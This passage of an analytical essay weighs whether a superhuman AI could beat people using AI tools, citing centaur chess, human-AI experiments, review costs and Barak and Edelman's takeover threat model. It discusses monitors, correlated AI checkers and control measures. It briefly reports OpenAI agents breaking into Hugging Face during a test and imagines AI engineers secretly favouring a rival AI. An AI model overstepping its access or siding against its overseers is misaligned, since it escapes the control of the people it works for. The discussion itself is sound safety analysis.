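Two papers are a very small sample, however, and the comparison favours the people. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions from high-quality papers, so they already knew that the human researchers had found something worth writing up. Many other research teams start on a promising question and get nowhere. Testing whether the agents are worse than people would require giving the same questions to several human teams who hadn't seen the answers, also for six days, and some of those teams would surely fail too. When judging the agents' work, the human researchers may also have preferred answers that resembled their own, though they knew the subject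 far better than an anonymous reviewer would.

The failure contrasts with AI's success on some of Erdős's conjectures. A conjecture is already a precise question, and a computer can check a proof of it. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide which experiment would be informative, notice when a result is an accident and judge whether the answer matters. No program can mark those decisions right or wrong. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of checkable problems much more easily than they can teach it good research judgement.

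An agent that is good only at the engineering still gives its owner an advantage, but the thinking left to humans limits how much faster a project can go, just as waiting for cells to grow does in a laboratory.

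## People with AI tools as the opponent

In the persuasion trials, researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the human debaters from using AI. Nobody could enforce a ban on AI in a real struggle over money or power. Barak and Edelman therefore think an AI's advantage has to hold against people who use AI themselves. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

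The comparison depends on Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term AI. A short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. A long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good before trying it. Both firms have short-term AI, which Barak and Edelman expect to supply most of AI's power. The all-AI firm's only extra advantage is its AI chief executive, which they expect to add little because superior forecasting helps less over long periods.

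An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human executive can follow that reasoning and check the market share later. An AI chief executive's best plan might be more like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has a good answer to every reply that could follow. Such a plan has no short explanation, so the firm's owners would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that plans of this kind work outside games.

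One reader objected that an AI needs only one such plan to work. Another doubted the distinction because scientists and engineers also plan far ahead. A good software engineer, for example, designs a program early on to suit its later needs. If the second reader is right, training AI to be an excellent engineer may also teach it some of the strategy that the comparison leaves to the chief executive, and the human-led firm would then have long-term AI too, even if it didn't want it.

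In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that better AI can improve both sides of the comparison.

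A team with the same AI as its rival can at least tie by copying the AI's answers. A team falls behind if its members are slow, overrule good answers, or have a worse AI.

### When chess teams stopped winning

Freestyle chess lets players use any programs they like, and players call a team of people and engines a centaur. Two American amateurs won the first of eight big freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. A team running the supercomputer Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

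In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo used a 2013 version of Stockfish to judge the moves in 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years. Whether the freestyle players did better depends on the measure. They had 85 of the 100 best results for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly under half of the best results for average error size.

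The best direct evidence comes from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the tournament's director. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, an average score of 56 per cent.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
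| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A score of 56 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, but the centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. If they had played each colour equally often, they would have scored about 54 per cent. Two equally strong sides would also produce a gap in wins this large about one time in ten. The centaurs were probably still slightly ahead in 2014, but they had only an even score against Cryptic, which ran on unusually powerful computers.

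Nickel thought that people contributed by preparing openings, deciding how long to analyse a position and comparing engines that disagreed. They also slowed their teams down and made mistakes. In one game, a player with Black trusted his engines and settled for a draw, although Stockfish would have found a winning move in about three minutes. Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest it. His opponent was running Komodo, which showed the move while Black was still thinking.

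By 2017 an engine called Zor had won a major freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Its human player complained in the thread *$20,000 ICUC* that only the tie-break rules had kept him in third place. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a discussion among the competitors, Ozymandias put the draw rate at 89 per cent after allowing for mouse slips and lost connections. With so many draws, a side that scored 51 per cent on average would need about 1,000 games to show that its lead wasn't luck.

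Gwern writes that by 2018 centaurs (human-computer teams) no longer added anything over engines alone, but gives no data. Barak and Edelman know of no major centaur tournament since the 2017 release of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, and presume that the human partner had become superfluous. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now even chooses which engine to follow. The advantage of adding a human therefore seems to have ended between 2014 and 2018, though nobody has measured the date well.

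Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who teams up with a chess engine can now do little better than defer to it. But if both sides play almost perfectly, a more intelligent engine can't gain much over the team. In chess, people can therefore become unnecessary without the machine gaining a decisive edge over a team that copies it.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reports a broader prediction by Gwern that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years. Chess fits if the count starts with the 2005 tournaments, but not if it starts with Garry Kasparov's first such match in 1998. A reader replied that games with few options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work.

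### Experiments outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Combining them helped where people had been better than the AI, but tended to hurt where the AI had been better.

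In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. If the people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 88 per cent of the time. The people evidently didn't know when to overrule the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90, so the combination can outperform both. Much of this AI was older and narrower than today's language models, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

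Two trials by Ethan Goh and colleagues show that, even within medicine, people with AI tools can gain almost none of the AI's advantage or nearly all of it. In the 2024 trial, 50 doctors working through diagnostic cases scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. In the 2025 trial, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

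People without medical training had more trouble. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they received the full description, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent. These people did no better than those who used whatever other sources they liked. Many of those using the models left out details the model needed or missed the right answer when the model gave it.

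Experts can also lose time by using AI. METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, although they thought it had saved them time. In February 2026 METR wrote that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many of them didn't want to work without AI.

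Most of these experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, and many participants had little practice using it, whereas a company fighting for survival would train its staff and reorganise its work. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about which of Barak and Edelman's two firms would win over several years. Still, the results count against assuming that people with an AI are automatically at least as good as the AI alone.

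### The test scores of leaders

Barak and Edelman defend the human chief executive partly by citing the Swedish army tests, on which future leaders scored lower than future doctors. Yet the heads of large firms earned about 1.9 million kronor a year, three times as much as doctors. If more intelligence made executives much better, firms paying that much would presumably look for it. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends largely on something else.

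Their test, whether leaders come from the top 0.1 per cent, is too strict. If large-firm executives scored on average 0.85 standard deviations above everyone else, with the same spread, men in the top 0.1 per cent would make up about 1.3 per cent of these executives, over twelve times their share of the population. Nearly 99 per cent of executives would still come from outside that group because so few people are in it. The calculation doesn't show that higher scores cause success, and a narrower spread among executives would lower the top group's share.

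The scores compare people only with one another, which is a larger problem. Gwern notes that most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, a tiny range compared with what a computer can store. Differences in running speed among postmen probably explain little about how much post each one delivers, but a postman with a van could deliver much more. An AI executive could read every contract in the company or question a thousand managers at once, and the Swedish conscripts' scores don't measure the value of those abilities.

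Barak and Edelman argue that minds beyond the human range might matter less than this suggests. A simple computer becomes universal once it passes a certain threshold, meaning that it can carry out any computation with enough time and memory. They think people passed a similar threshold with language and writing, so that humanity's power now depends on its combined resources rather than on each person's intelligence. Gwern replies that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might also understand civilisation in principle. An agent in a contest with a deadline may lack the time and memory this would take.

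The Swedish data therefore give a reason to doubt that a slightly cleverer executive would dominate an industry, but they provide almost no evidence about an executive that works thousands of times faster or has many copies working at once.

### How long a four-month lead matters

The human-led firm also needs AI engineers as good as its rival's. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The estimate covers only released models, so the gap may be larger when a laboratory has a better model it hasn't released. But many people can pay to use the best closed models instead of waiting for open ones to catch up.

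Whether four months is long depends on how many decisions fit into it. Suppose the leader wins 51 per cent of equal, independent rounds until its rival catches up.

| Time per round | Rounds in four months | Chance that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 17 | 53% |
| 1 day | 121 | 59% |
| 1 hour | About 2,900 | 86% |
| 1 minute | About 175,000 | Over 99.9% |

A four-month lead could settle a contest in trading or computer security but would hardly matter in one decided by weekly negotiations. Political campaigns and hidden laboratories, which Barak and Edelman mention as possible parts of a takeover plan, would probably take years. Three years is nine times as long as people would need to catch up with the original model.

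But the leader may also improve, in which case people who start four months behind are still four months behind three years later. A longer contest then favours the leader, whose edge lasts throughout. The outcome depends on whether four-month-old AI is good enough for defence. A four-month-old program may be competent enough to check a bank's payments but miss a new kind of attack on the bank's software.

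### Slow review, shared faults and copies

Human review can remove most of the speed a team gains from AI. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) used professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, but reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes, and the work was as good as an expert's in about 39 per cent of cases. If the expert redoes the rest, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times faster than an expert makes the team only 1.12 times faster.

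Even if GPT-5's work were always good, full review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. Checking one task in twenty would make the team about 40 times faster than an expert, but most of the bad work would get through. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when people must approve every step, they tend either to approve steps without really checking them or to lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. These could preserve much of the speed, as long as the monitors detect the mistakes that matter.

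AI can do some of the checking, but the checker may share the faults of the system it checks. If two AI checkers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, together they miss 0.25 per cent when their errors are independent and 5 per cent when their errors are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss about 2.6 per cent, so the second checker catches only about half of what the first misses. Two copies of one model could make nearly identical errors.

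The tools may also share the rival's goals. Barak and Edelman claim that short-term AI can't, by design, have long-term goals such as taking over the world. They admit in a footnote that training with short tasks might accidentally produce such goals, though they think this is easier to avoid than aligning a long-term AI. A short task doesn't guarantee limited behaviour either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while taking a test. If the AI engineers in the human-led firm favoured the other side, hiring more would weaken the firm. An older or simpler model might be safer to trust, but using one would give up some of the capability that was supposed to keep the contest even.

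Gwern adds that AI doesn't need to outperform people individually. A world-class Go player takes more than fifteen years to train and comes from a pool of millions of children, but an engineer can copy AlphaZero to another computer. This weakens Naam's argument that the first smarter-than-human AI would be less capable than the thousands of people who built it. If a company can afford 50,000 copies, the comparison is between two large organisations.

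However, copies need computers, and an AI with 1 per cent of the world's computing power would face opponents with 99 times as much, who can copy their tools too. Copying favours the AI only if its copies use their hardware much better, or if people hold back their own hardware because they don't trust the AI tools that would run on it.

### Who starts in control

People also start with control of the institutions and the hardware. AI as Normal Technology argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires company directors to be natural persons. Greater intelligence wouldn't make an AI eligible, although it might find a human director willing to act on its instructions.

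Because people decide where to use AI, they can prepare before a conflict starts. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI programmers to write software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would also help against human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what its job requires. Such measures could force an AI to take large, visible risks instead of many small ones, which favours the side with more resources.

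These advantages are strongest before people come to depend on the AI. A firm can disconnect an experimental AI adviser with little disruption, but if AI writes its software, answers its customers and orders its stock, disconnecting it may mean closing the firm. A rival that keeps its own AI running would gain from the closure, so each firm has a reason to wait for the other to disconnect first.
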